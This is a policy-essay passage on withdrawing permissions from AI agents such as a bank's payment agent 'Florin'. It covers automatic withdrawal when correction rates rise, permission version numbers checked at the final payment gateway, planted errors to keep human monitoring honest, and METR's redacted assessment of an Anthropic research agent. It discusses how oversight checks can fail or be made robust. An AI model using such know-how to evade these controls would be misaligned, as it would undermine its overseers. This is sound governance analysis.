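In principle, permission is easier to withdraw from software than from people. The bank can close Florin's access in minutes, without having to dismiss or retrain it, and Utah can end Doctronic's agreement at any time. Weber and Taneja would make the first step of withdrawal automatic, so an agent would lose a skill's autonomy as soon as people had to correct too much of its work. The rule would apply even if an official who had spent a year helping to develop the product had become attached to it.

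Withdrawing permission also has to stop actions already under way. Florin might approve a payment at 10:00 and lose its permission at 10:05, before the bank sends the money at 10:10. Shajari proposes numbering each version of the agent's permissions. The payment carries the number that was current when Florin approved it, and the last gateway before the money moves rejects the payment if the number has since changed. The gateway must be at the point where the action takes effect, because a check made only at 10:00 would miss the withdrawal at 10:05.

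The automatic rule depends on people noticing bad work. If customers stop reading Florin's monthly summary, the correction rate falls and Florin seems to improve. Weber and Taneja therefore recommend planting occasional errors, a check that could also be used on Pennyworth's adviser.

Legal objections could also slow the authority down. A company refused permission may go to court, where an official's impression that a system "seemed unreliable" would carry little weight. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) says sandbox results must be traceable and legally defensible if they are to support decisions on authorizing self-driving cars under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act. For Florin, this would mean keeping the version number, the instructions, the inputs and the reviewer's decision for every payment in the trial.

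The disruption from withdrawing permission would differ greatly among the three cases. If Doctronic's system lost its permission, its doctors would have to approve renewals again. Florin's customers would have the nuisance of paying their bills themselves, and some might miss a payment. The disruption would be worse if hundreds of apps used the same model and a fault forced regulators to stop them all in one week.

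Withdrawing a permission from the research agent wouldn't undo its work. The company would still have the experiments, the code and any model trained with them. It would also have a strong reason to resist the suspension, especially if the fault that prompted it had not yet harmed anyone. If agents accounted for the whole doubling in METR's estimate, a company that stopped using them for six months would do half as much research as an identical rival in that time, and would end up about three months behind, measured at the rival's pace.

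An outside authority could be firmer, but it would need to see the evidence. METR's assessment shows that this is possible, but also that the public may learn little from it. METR saw confidential material and could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to say that there had been redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

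A regulator could work under similar confidentiality, publish its decision, and list the kinds of evidence it used. Outsiders would then know at least that much, and competitors wouldn't get the company's secrets. But METR is a nonprofit with no legal power over the companies it studies. If it had concluded that a research agent should lose access to Anthropic's chips, it could have said so publicly, but Anthropic would have decided what to do.
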